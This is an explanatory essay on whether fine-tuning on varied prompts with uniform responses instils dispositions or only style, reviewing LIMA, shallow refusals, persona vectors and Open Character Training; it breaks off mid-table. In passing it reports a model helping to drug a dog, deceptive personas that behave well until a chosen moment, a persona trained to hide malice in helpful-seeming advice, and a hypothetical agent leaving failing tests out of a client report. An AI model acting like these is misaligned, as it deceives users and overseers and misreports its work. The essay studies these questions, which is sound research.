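# Do varied prompts paired with uniform responses give a language model stable dispositions or only a surface style?

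## The training recipe and the question it raises

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on examples, each pairing a request with the response they want. A common recipe varies the requests as much as possible but keeps the responses alike, so that a question about set theory and a worried message about a first conference get answers in the same voice. Models trained this way tend to sound like their examples. Researchers disagree about whether these models also make choices like those in the examples when a situation is one the examples never covered.

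### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in books, web pages, code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction takes a lot of knowledge. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs a method of multiplication, and to continue a forum argument, it needs some representation of the people arguing, including their goals and ways of writing. A base model can therefore produce candid, flattering or rude text before anyone fine-tunes it.

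Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of prompt and response. For a dataset D of prompts x and responses y, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. Training makes the example responses more probable. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the goal of this stage as teaching a model to follow instructions and respond in the desired format and style.

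Preference training usually comes next. Human raters or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to these comparisons, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected responses themselves. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the targets of this stage, so developers often train style and values together.

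*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and gives a sense of the scale of training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The chat version then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2,152,112 prompts, preference training on 259,922, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

### The LIMA dataset

The recipe is easier to see in a far smaller dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. To test the idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches a format for knowledge the model already has, they collected diverse prompts and responses that were "stylistically aligned with each other", in the voice of a helpful assistant.

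| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | How the team made the responses alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | Automatic filters |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | A new stock opening, links removed |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | Selection by hand |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | Light editing of some examples |
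| The authors themselves | 200 | 334 | One tone throughout |

The team sampled questions from 174 sites in the Stack Exchange question-and-answer network, from programming to cooking, so that no single subject would dominate. They took highly rated questions and kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They also removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening, "This article...", with "The following answer...". They picked the Reddit examples by hand because voters there often reward jokes and sarcasm over serious replies.

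The authors wrote both the prompts and the answers for the last 200 examples, basing the prompts on their own interests and those of friends. One prompt asks for an interesting fact about geography, another for an email inviting friends to a book club. Many of the answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that improved the model's performance in early trials. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the authors answered these with partial or full refusals that explained why. Each of the 1,000 examples consists of a single request and a single response.

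The dataset is less uniform than its description suggests. Going by the averages in the table, roughly half of the response text comes from wikiHow and only about a tenth from the authors' own answers. The wikiHow prompts are also short "how to" titles, and their responses are by far the longest in the set. A model could learn both the general manner of an assistant and a habit of answering "how to" prompts with long articles.

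### Four examples and what they leave open

A dataset of four examples is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a developer writes these:

1. A user shares a poem and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. The response thanks the user for sharing it, gives the verdict that it is not ready because the second stanza repeats the first, and suggests a cut.
2. A user asks why a loop in a Python program skips items. The response thanks the user for including the code, explains that the loop deletes items from the same list it is reading, and suggests building a new list.
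3. A user asks whether a sourdough starter with pink streaks is still usable. The response thanks the user for checking first, warns that the starter is unsafe, and suggests beginning again in a clean jar.
4. A user asks which of two shares will rise more next year. The response thanks the user for the question, admits that there is no way to know, and suggests comparing the two companies' debts.

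The topics have nothing to do with each other, and the responses are all candid and courteous. A model that reproduces them perfectly could have learned any of the following:

- a layout, in which thanks come first, then a verdict, then a suggestion;
- a tone, polite and unhurried;
- a habit of disappointing people, since every one of the four users gets unwelcome news;
- honesty, meaning that the answer follows the evidence whether or not the user will like it;
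- a narrower rule, such as "answer this way in single-turn English chat", with nothing settled about any other setting.

The training objective does not distinguish a stable disposition from a surface style. It includes only the tokens of the four responses, so two models that give those responses the same probabilities get the same score, no matter how differently they would handle a fifth request. Which one the model learns must therefore depend on the base model and how training changes it.

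More data would help rule out some of the candidates. For example, a response that praises a good poem would be evidence against the habit of disappointing people. But no amount of single-turn English chat would be evidence against the rule that covers only single-turn English chat. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about assistants in general. The data show that a behavior should occur but rarely show exactly when it should and shouldn't. They note that if the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, a model may come to treat formal language as a request for code.

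Anthropic ran into a gap of this kind with its Claude 4 models. Most of the data meant to make those models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without software tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agentic tasks, in which a model calls tools and acts with little supervision.

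### Disposition and surface style

To call a glass fragile is to claim that it would break if struck. This can be true even if nobody ever strikes the glass, and it doesn't imply that the glass has an inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest version of this idea: a thing has a disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to obtain. We can describe a language model's dispositions in the same way without deciding whether the model has beliefs or feelings.

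A model's disposition is a tendency to make a certain kind of choice even when wording, format, task and setting change. Surface style consists of features of the writing, such as tone, layout and stock phrases, that can stay the same while the choices behind them change. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a broader term, "propensities", which covers both stylistic preferences and value alignment. This term puts a habit of opening with thanks in the same category as a habit of telling the truth. That is reasonable for setting up a measurement, but it obscures the distinction between disposition and style.

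Tests can distinguish the two. A tester can ask the model trained on the four examples whether some other spoiled food is safe to eat, and allow only a yes or a no. A one-word answer has no room for thanks or layout, but it can still be honest. The tester can also ask for a sales page for a heater with a known fault. The page can be courteous and still omit the fault. In both tests, the tester must compare the results with those of the same model before fine-tuning, which may have been just as honest.

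Philosophers have found two complications in the simple definition, and both apply to language models. Packing material can "mask" a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it "mimics" fragility if someone nearby hates the sound it makes when struck and would tear it apart on hearing it. Similarly, a prompt that tells a model to praise everything could mask candor instilled by training, and a prompt that tells it to be frank could make it mimic candor it was never trained to have.

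Instructions can have a large effect. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models on a measure of value alignment, each under five prompts that called for a neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate persona. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%, so some differences between the models persisted across prompts. Those differences may be partly stylistic, because the benchmark's judges are language models and could respond to how an answer reads.

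Nor does a disposition require the same behavior every time. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) borrows from personality research, where a trait is a spread of behavior around a stable level, and writes behavior as

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

with τ for the stable level, s(X) for the response to the situation and ε for noise. It cites a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74% of the variation in trait-related behavior lay within individuals rather than between them. Candid people are candid more often than others, with plenty of lapses. Applied to fine-tuning, the formula suggests what to look for. If training has instilled candor as a disposition, the general level τ goes up, and candid choices become more frequent even in settings absent from the data. If they become more frequent only in chats like the training examples, the change sits in s(X), and the result is conditional behavior.

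A model can also acquire the style alone. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports attempts to train dispositions such as self-correction into small models. The models learned the opening patterns, hedging phrases and wording of self-correction, but the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, recovered from its errors less often. Its recovery rate fell from 10.5% to 7.5%, and its score on a programming test fell from 36% to 28%. Models this small may lack the ability that the phrases are supposed to express, so the result clearly illustrates surface style but is weak evidence about larger models.

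### Three senses of "uniform"

Responses can be uniform in wording, in manner or in values, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

Responses share *wording* when the same phrases recur, like the stock opening that LIMA uses for its wikiHow articles. A text search can check whether a phrase also appears in responses to new prompts, but finding it there shows nothing about the model's choices.

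Responses share a *manner* when their tone and structure match but their phrases differ. Most of LIMA's uniformity is of this kind. A shared manner can also be a by-product of having one model write much of the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older models' responses with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which probably gave the new responses a common manner, whether or not that was intended.

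Responses share *values* when the same priorities decide what each one recommends or refuses. The thirteen refusals in LIMA show this most directly. Anthropic built a dataset around shared values, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas and a Claude model rewrites each response to fit the relevant part of a constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Values can stay the same while manner changes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) observes that a person may write formally at work and casually to friends without becoming someone else, so long as the values behind the behavior stay consistent.

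The four miniature examples are uniform in both manner and values, so it would be hard to tell whether a model trained on them had learned the values or only the manner. A better experiment would vary the two separately. One version of the dataset could keep every response candid but vary the delivery, with some responses blunt, some warm and some formatted as tables. Another could keep every response courteous but make only some of them honest.

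### Three views of what the recipe teaches

On the *style view*, fine-tuning teaches a model how to present what it already learned in pretraining, and uniform responses give it little more than a recognizable way of writing. On the *character view*, each example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, and training makes the assistant more like that character in everything it does. On the *invariance view*, training makes a behavior stable only across the kinds of prompts and settings that varied in the training data.

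Suppose the model trained on the four examples works as an agent for a software company. Three tests fail, and it has been told to write a status report that will please the client. The style view predicts a polite, well-organized report that mentions the failures only if the model would have mentioned them before fine-tuning. The character view predicts that the report will mention the failures, because a candid person would. The invariance view makes no prediction about the failures, because all four examples were chats, so the setting never varied.

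## The case that the recipe teaches only a surface style

The style view grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named and built LIMA to test. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, here meaning the training that turns the model into an assistant, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model given a question about cleaning a kettle might continue with an answer, three more questions about kettles, or an advertisement. It can already write all of these, and fine-tuning makes the answer the usual continuation.

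Zhou and colleagues inferred that if training has so little left to teach, a rather small set of examples should be enough. The best argument for the style view is similar. LIMA's dataset has about 750,000 tokens, while a modern base model is trained on trillions. A dataset that small could easily teach a tone, but it is hard to see how it could teach judgment about spoiled food, share prices and failing tests. If it adds only tone, the model will judge new situations as it would have before this training.

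### How well 1,000 examples worked

In the main test, from the spring of 2023, crowd workers compared one response from LIMA with one from another assistant, all of them now obsolete, on each of 300 prompts. They could prefer either response or say that neither was significantly better.

| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
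| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The Alpaca result is the most telling, because Alpaca started from the same base model as LIMA and was trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues put more emphasis on the comparison with GPT-4, reporting that LIMA's responses were equal or better in 43% of cases. *MetaAI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of this 43% consists of ties, and estimates that LIMA would win only 29% of the comparisons if ties were not allowed. It also criticizes the team for running no standard benchmarks. Some commenters defended the study, arguing that human judgments can be more informative than flawed benchmarks and that GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. A more basic limit, for the question of dispositions, is that the workers chose the response they liked better,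 and they may have liked it for its manner.

The team also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half of them excellent, and only six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled some training example in format, so the team also tested 20 that did not, including a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. Of those responses, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. Formats, at least, carried over to new tasks after very little training. When the team added six training examples with unusual layouts, such as a product page with fixed sections, LIMA could write a marketing plan with the sections a user asked for, although the data contained no marketing plans.

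To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 examples with varied Stack Exchange questions scored higher than one trained on 2,000 examples with wikiHow's "how to" titles. The team credits the diversity of the prompts but acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. One obvious difference is length. Removing the filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. Since those filters selected for both quality and style, this result doesn't show how much uniform responses contribute. Increasing the filtered data up to sixteenfold made no difference.

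The safety test comes closest to measuring a disposition. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. One user had a crush on a colleague and wanted to break up his relationship. LIMA called this unethical and suggested respecting the relationship. Another wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog without leaving signs. LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Both answers sound like the same helpful assistant, but LIMA discouraged one plan and helped with the other, as the style view would predict. *MetaAI* points out that its authors picked most of the prompts themselves and never gave them to the other assistants. There is also no score for LIMA's base model, so we can't tell how much the 13 refusals in its training data contributed to the 80%.

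### When the conversation continues

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA in ten live conversations, although it had been trained only on single exchanges. In six of the conversations, it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. They then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained the base model again on these 30 dialogues and the original 1,000 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

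The team took this as further evidence for their hypothesis. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the model must already have had the ability. That inference is sound, but it concerns only the ability. The behavior failed in a setting that never varied in training and recovered once the data included that setting, as the invariance view predicts. The style view can accommodate the result by counting multi-turn chat as one more format. The result is harder to reconcile with a strong form of the character view, because a helpful character should stay helpful in the third exchange. But losing track of a conversation may be a failure of competence rather than character, and ten conversations graded by the model's own developers are weak evidence for any of the three views.

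### Counting the tokens that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuned models with their base models token by token. The fine-tuned model answered each prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. Across 1,000 prompts, Llama 2's base version ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens whose ranks differed most between the models were mostly words like "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". The models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

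If fine-tuning changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three sample assistant-style answers. Language models graded the results out of 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. The team cautioned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* later found that the method trails fine-tuning on MT-Bench, an established chat benchmark, especially with more capable base models.

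In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) came closer to imitating fine-tuned models by giving base models better examples and rough hints about the content of the answer. The resulting responses were as similar to a fine-tuned model's as that model's own responses were to one another. The hints explain part of this similarity. The paper also reports a change beyond wording. On controversial yes-or-no questions, Llama 2's base version usually took a side, while its chat version much more often presented both. Fine-tuning made balanced answers the norm, though a base model can also produce them.

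The token counts are weaker evidence for the style view than they first appear. At each position, the base model is continuing the fine-tuned model's text, so after "I cannot help with" it will probably continue the refusal, even if it would not have refused by itself. A single word can also reflect both style and a choice about content. In the status report about three failing tests, "However" could introduce the failures.

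Changing a few tokens can also have a large effect. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examined models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In their solutions to competition mathematics, between 83% and 98% of positions had barely changed. The team then let each trained model write its solutions but replaced some of its tokens with the base model's choices. Replacing about 5% of the tokens cut one model's accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, and replacing about 10% cut another's from 44.8% to below 8.5%, which returned both to the level of the base model. Many of the substituted words looked like reasonable alternatives. The models were trained in reasoning rather than manner, and supervised fine-tuning changed a larger share of positions, but the experiment still undermines the inference that training changed nothing important if it changed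 few tokens.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, proposed a stricter test. Most of a language model's layers serve to turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final matrix converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only an adjustment to the final matrix, so that the scores came as close as possible to those of the chat version:

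$$\hat{l}_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Here f_b(x_t) is the output of the frozen layers for the text so far, W_b is the base model's final matrix and ΔW is the adjustment. A model altered in this way can favor different words, but it processes the text exactly as before. The team defines whatever the adjustment can reproduce as superficial knowledge. These are their results for Llama 2 7B, along with those for the same model fine-tuned on LIMA's data:

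| Test | Base | Base with LIMA training | Base with adjusted output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness (lower is better) | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Grade-school math | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The adjusted layer reproduced all of the chat version's gain in safety. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness but only 58% of the gain in math. On a problem about the total cost of a pastry order, the adjusted model laid out the steps as a good solution would and got all three subtotals right, but it added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

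LIMA's column counts against the idea that a few examples are enough. Fine-tuning on the LIMA data made both this model and the larger one *more* likely to give toxic and harmful answers. A plausible explanation is that nearly all of the examples show an assistant doing what the user asks, and 13 refusals are too few to offset them. If so, the models learned more than a style, but not the values they were meant to learn.

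The word "superficial" also has a technical meaning here. A model that refuses a harmful request its base model would have granted has made a different choice, even if the change behind it is small. Chen and colleagues showed that a very simple mechanism can produce such choices. It is a separate question whether the choices persist when the task and setting change.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

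There is evidence that a model's disposition to refuse often does not persist past the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. On a benchmark of harmful requests, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its responses with the stock phrases "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model will usually go on to refuse if its response starts with such a phrase. But if the safety-trained model's response gets past the opening without refusing, the rest is much like the base model's text.

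Refusals are weaker once an answer has begun to comply, which is probably the best evidence for the style view where values are concerned. A model disposed to avoid harm would do so in the middle of an answer as well as at the start. Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data, where people write sample refusals that begin at the first word and hardly ever write an answer that starts to comply and then stops. When the team added such answers, training affected more of the response and refusals became more robust. The finding therefore also fits the invariance view, because the point at which refusals began had hardly varied, and varying it helped.

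The measurements come from old models, but researchers still treat the problem as current. *ShallowDefend* (2026) starts from the premise that safety training is shallow, and trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. This spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment instead of concentrating it in the opening words.

### Style levels off and reasoning does not

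Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx gave the most direct reply to the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned models from three families on growing numbers of examples and scored them on objective benchmarks. On math and multi-step reasoning questions, errors of style and format stopped falling after about 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the largest training set, which for math had 7,500 examples. Overall, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with b fitted to each case. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

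Another of their results casts doubt on preference studies such as LIMA's. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. But a GPT-4o judge, using LIMA's instructions for raters, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. The judge did favor the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so style doesn't always outweigh accuracy. Still, the judge overlooked so many wrong answers that its preferences can't be a reliable test of whether a model's values have changed.

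Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides have been talking past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They measure how much information a model still needs before it can perform a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

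Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training data or a set of changes to the weights. Under the hypothesis, short programs are enough for many hard tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on grade-school math. Raghavendra and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the last few points on a task can take far more information than most of the others. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what an output layer can do.

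Their definition makes the hypothesis defensible but less useful to the style view. The instruction "Always recommend whatever earns the seller most." is only 384 bits of plain text. A model that followed it would give different advice on almost every purchase, and could do so in any tone. A short program can specify either a style or a set of priorities, so its length doesn't show which one a model has learned.

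### Knowledge from pretraining and choices in new settings

The style view doesn't follow even if the hypothesis is correct and fine-tuning only selects among things a base model can already write. Fine-tuning could make candid answers more likely in every setting, which would instill a disposition without adding any knowledge, or it could make them more likely only in chats.

*MetaAI* uses the same premise to argue that a small dataset can't make a model safe. Pretraining also supplies deceptive characters, including some who would behave well until a particular moment, and these characters fit every example in a set of good responses. One commenter fairly objected that eliminating bad behavior was never part of the hypothesis. Even so, the good responses don't rule out the deceptive characters, and the four miniature examples left the same gap.

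*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what models know from how they answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from a model's internal activations, then compared their results with the model's own replies. On negated statements of fact, the probes told true from false perfectly in all six base models, but several of the models answered badly, and one tended to get the answers backwards. Supervised fine-tuning corrected two of them, mostly through changes in the middle layers. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the models also held the relevant information, but post-training made their answers worse on average. The information therefore came largely from pretraining, which is broadly consistent with the hypothesis. Later training changed how the models used that information, and not just in the final layers.

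Laubrock then tried to steer the judgment by adding 2,000 news texts, correctly labeled as human or AI, to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. On his scale, zero is chance and a negative score means the model tends to reverse the labels. The trained model scored 4.28 on new texts of the same kind, 2.18 on newspaper articles from a different source and 1.39 on textbook summaries. It scored −0.58 on short chat messages, because the features that identified AI-written news did not distinguish AI-written chat in the same way.

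## The case that the recipe instills a lasting character

Both the character view and the style view assume that pretraining supplies almost everything an assistant can do. They differ over whether fine-tuning selects a character or a format. The training responses carry little information about situations the data left out if fine-tuning selects a format, but a lot if it selects a character, because people who are candid about a poem tend to be candid about other things too.

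Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, including the Assistant that answers users. For any training prompt x and response y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect training on the pair to make the Assistant more like that character.

### How a response becomes evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe this as a change in a probability distribution. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the response and lowers the probability of those that predicted the opposite. For a persona c and a dataset D of n examples, Bayes' rule gives

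$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here P(c) is the probability of persona c before fine-tuning, and P(y_i | x_i, c) is the probability that this persona would respond to prompt x_i with y_i.

The four miniature examples can show how this works. Suppose only three personas are possible: a candid one, a flatterer who tells users what they want to hear, and a pessimist who discourages everyone. All four users get unwelcome news, and a fifth example then praises a good poem. The numbers are illustrative.

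| Persona | Before training | Chance of giving each unwelcome verdict | After four examples | Chance of giving the praise | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 20% | 80% | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Flatterer | 70% | 20% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 90% | 44% | 10% | 9% |

The first four examples nearly rule out the flatterer but barely separate the candid persona from the pessimist. The fifth example separates those two. We predict the model's behavior in a new situation by averaging over the personas, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of mentioning failing tests in a report to a client is 90% for the candid persona, 20% for the flatterer and 95% for the pessimist. The model's chance of mentioning them rises from about 42% before training to about 89% after it, although no example involved a client or a report.

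The calculation also shows why a developer would vary the prompts. If all the examples had been about sourdough, they would have perfectly fitted a baker who is frank about bread but flatters people about everything else. Examples of frank responses about poems, code and share prices make that character improbable.

Even so, no number of chats can rule out a character who is candid in chats but evasive in reports to clients. Training on chats leaves that character as likely, relative to a consistently candid one, as it was after pretraining. The character view therefore relies heavily on which traits go together in pretraining text. It should predict well when the traits nearly always occur together, and badly when the text describes many people who are frank with friends and guarded at work.

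The Bayesian description is also an idealization, since training adjusts weights and doesn't update probabilities over a list of personas. Marks and colleagues consider the literal claim that fine-tuning is conditioning "somewhat too strong", and they don't expect training to produce one coherent character that never changes with context. The prompt supplies evidence too, and a long prompt full of examples of an assistant granting harmful requests can outweigh what the model learned in training.

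### Behavior that no training response contained

Some of the best support for this view comes from models that learned things that weren't in their training responses. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It could then answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. Learning only a style of writing might explain old-fashioned words, but it wouldn't explain the wrong number of states. The answer does fit the kind of person who would use those bird names, since that person would probably have lived when there were 38 states.

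In another experiment, the training text consisted of many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's German. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants also pick up traits from third-person stories about human characters who resemble them. This goes somewhat beyond the update described above, because a story about someone else is not direct evidence about the Assistant.

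None of these experiments used varied prompts with uniform responses. They show that a model can learn more than a writing style from its training data, but not that it usually does.

### Traits as directions inside the model

If training shifts a model among characters it already knows, researchers might be able to find traces of those characters in its activations. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to do so in 2025, in *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and adapt it to base models. It has three steps:

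1. Write one prompt that brings out a trait, such as malice, and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts, and keep the answers that a judge model rates as coherent and as showing the intended behavior.
3. Average the model's activations at one layer over each set of answers, then subtract one average from the other.

The difference is the persona vector, v. Adding it to the activations h while the model writes should produce more of the trait:

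$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The number c sets the strength, and μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer. According to Marks and colleagues, the 2025 study found such vectors for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data could all strengthen or weaken these traits. So the same internal direction was active whether a model was told to play a character or became more like one through training.

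*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how narrow training could have broad effects. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the activations on every input. If that vector represents a trait, training amounts to permanently steering the model toward that trait, which can then appear in response to any prompt. Limiting a behavior to one topic would be more complicated, because the model would also have to detect the topic.

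Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Usable vectors for these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The researchers conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

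Their results for the separate training stages are less favorable to the character view. After supervised fine-tuning, only the rudeness vector had weakened, which the team attributes to the polite tone of the training responses. The vectors for malice and sycophancy weakened only after preference training, which penalized harmful content. This roughly fits the style view, since imitating polite responses changed the model's manners, and the traits closer to values changed when training addressed them directly. However, the measure is indirect because it records how far a vector can push the model, not how the model behaves without one.

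A persona vector also can't show whether a trait is a disposition or a surface style, because the method works for any trait that a judge can recognize in text and finds rudeness as easily as malice.

### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to the recipe, reuses LIMA's prompts. It gave 11 personas to each of three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Eight are mostly ways of talking, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and over-apologetic. The other three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that seems helpful.

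Training had three stages. The team first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The one for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

In the second stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered LIMA's prompts, along with new ones relevant to the persona. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization then trained that model to favor the larger model's answers over its own. This is a fairly pure form of the varied-prompt recipe, though it uses preferences instead of simple imitation and starts from models that were already assistants.

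In the third stage, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The team fine-tuned it on these 12,000 transcripts to fill in details that the constitution lacked. For instance, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

#### Which traits the models choose

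Models' descriptions of their own personalities often fail to match their behavior, so the team tested which traits the models chose to adopt. A system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge model guessed which trait it had chosen. The team used 25,000 such answers to rank the traits with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players from their wins and losses.

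Before training, the three models ranked traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. After all three had learned the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to their persona, although the constitutions described only the behavior the team wanted. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the intent of the constitution as well as its wording. The Bayesian account predicts this, since evidence for a gentle character is also evidence against an arrogant one.

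#### Whether the persona survives contrary prompts

To test whether the models would drop their personas when asked, the team gave them 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". The team then used a classifier to identify the persona from the response. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering with vectors held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models' personas were the easiest to recognize on average, ahead of those of models that had skipped the third stage.

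In another test, the original model answered a prompt as an ordinary assistant, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the second response. The F1 scores below combine how many cases of a persona the classifier finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
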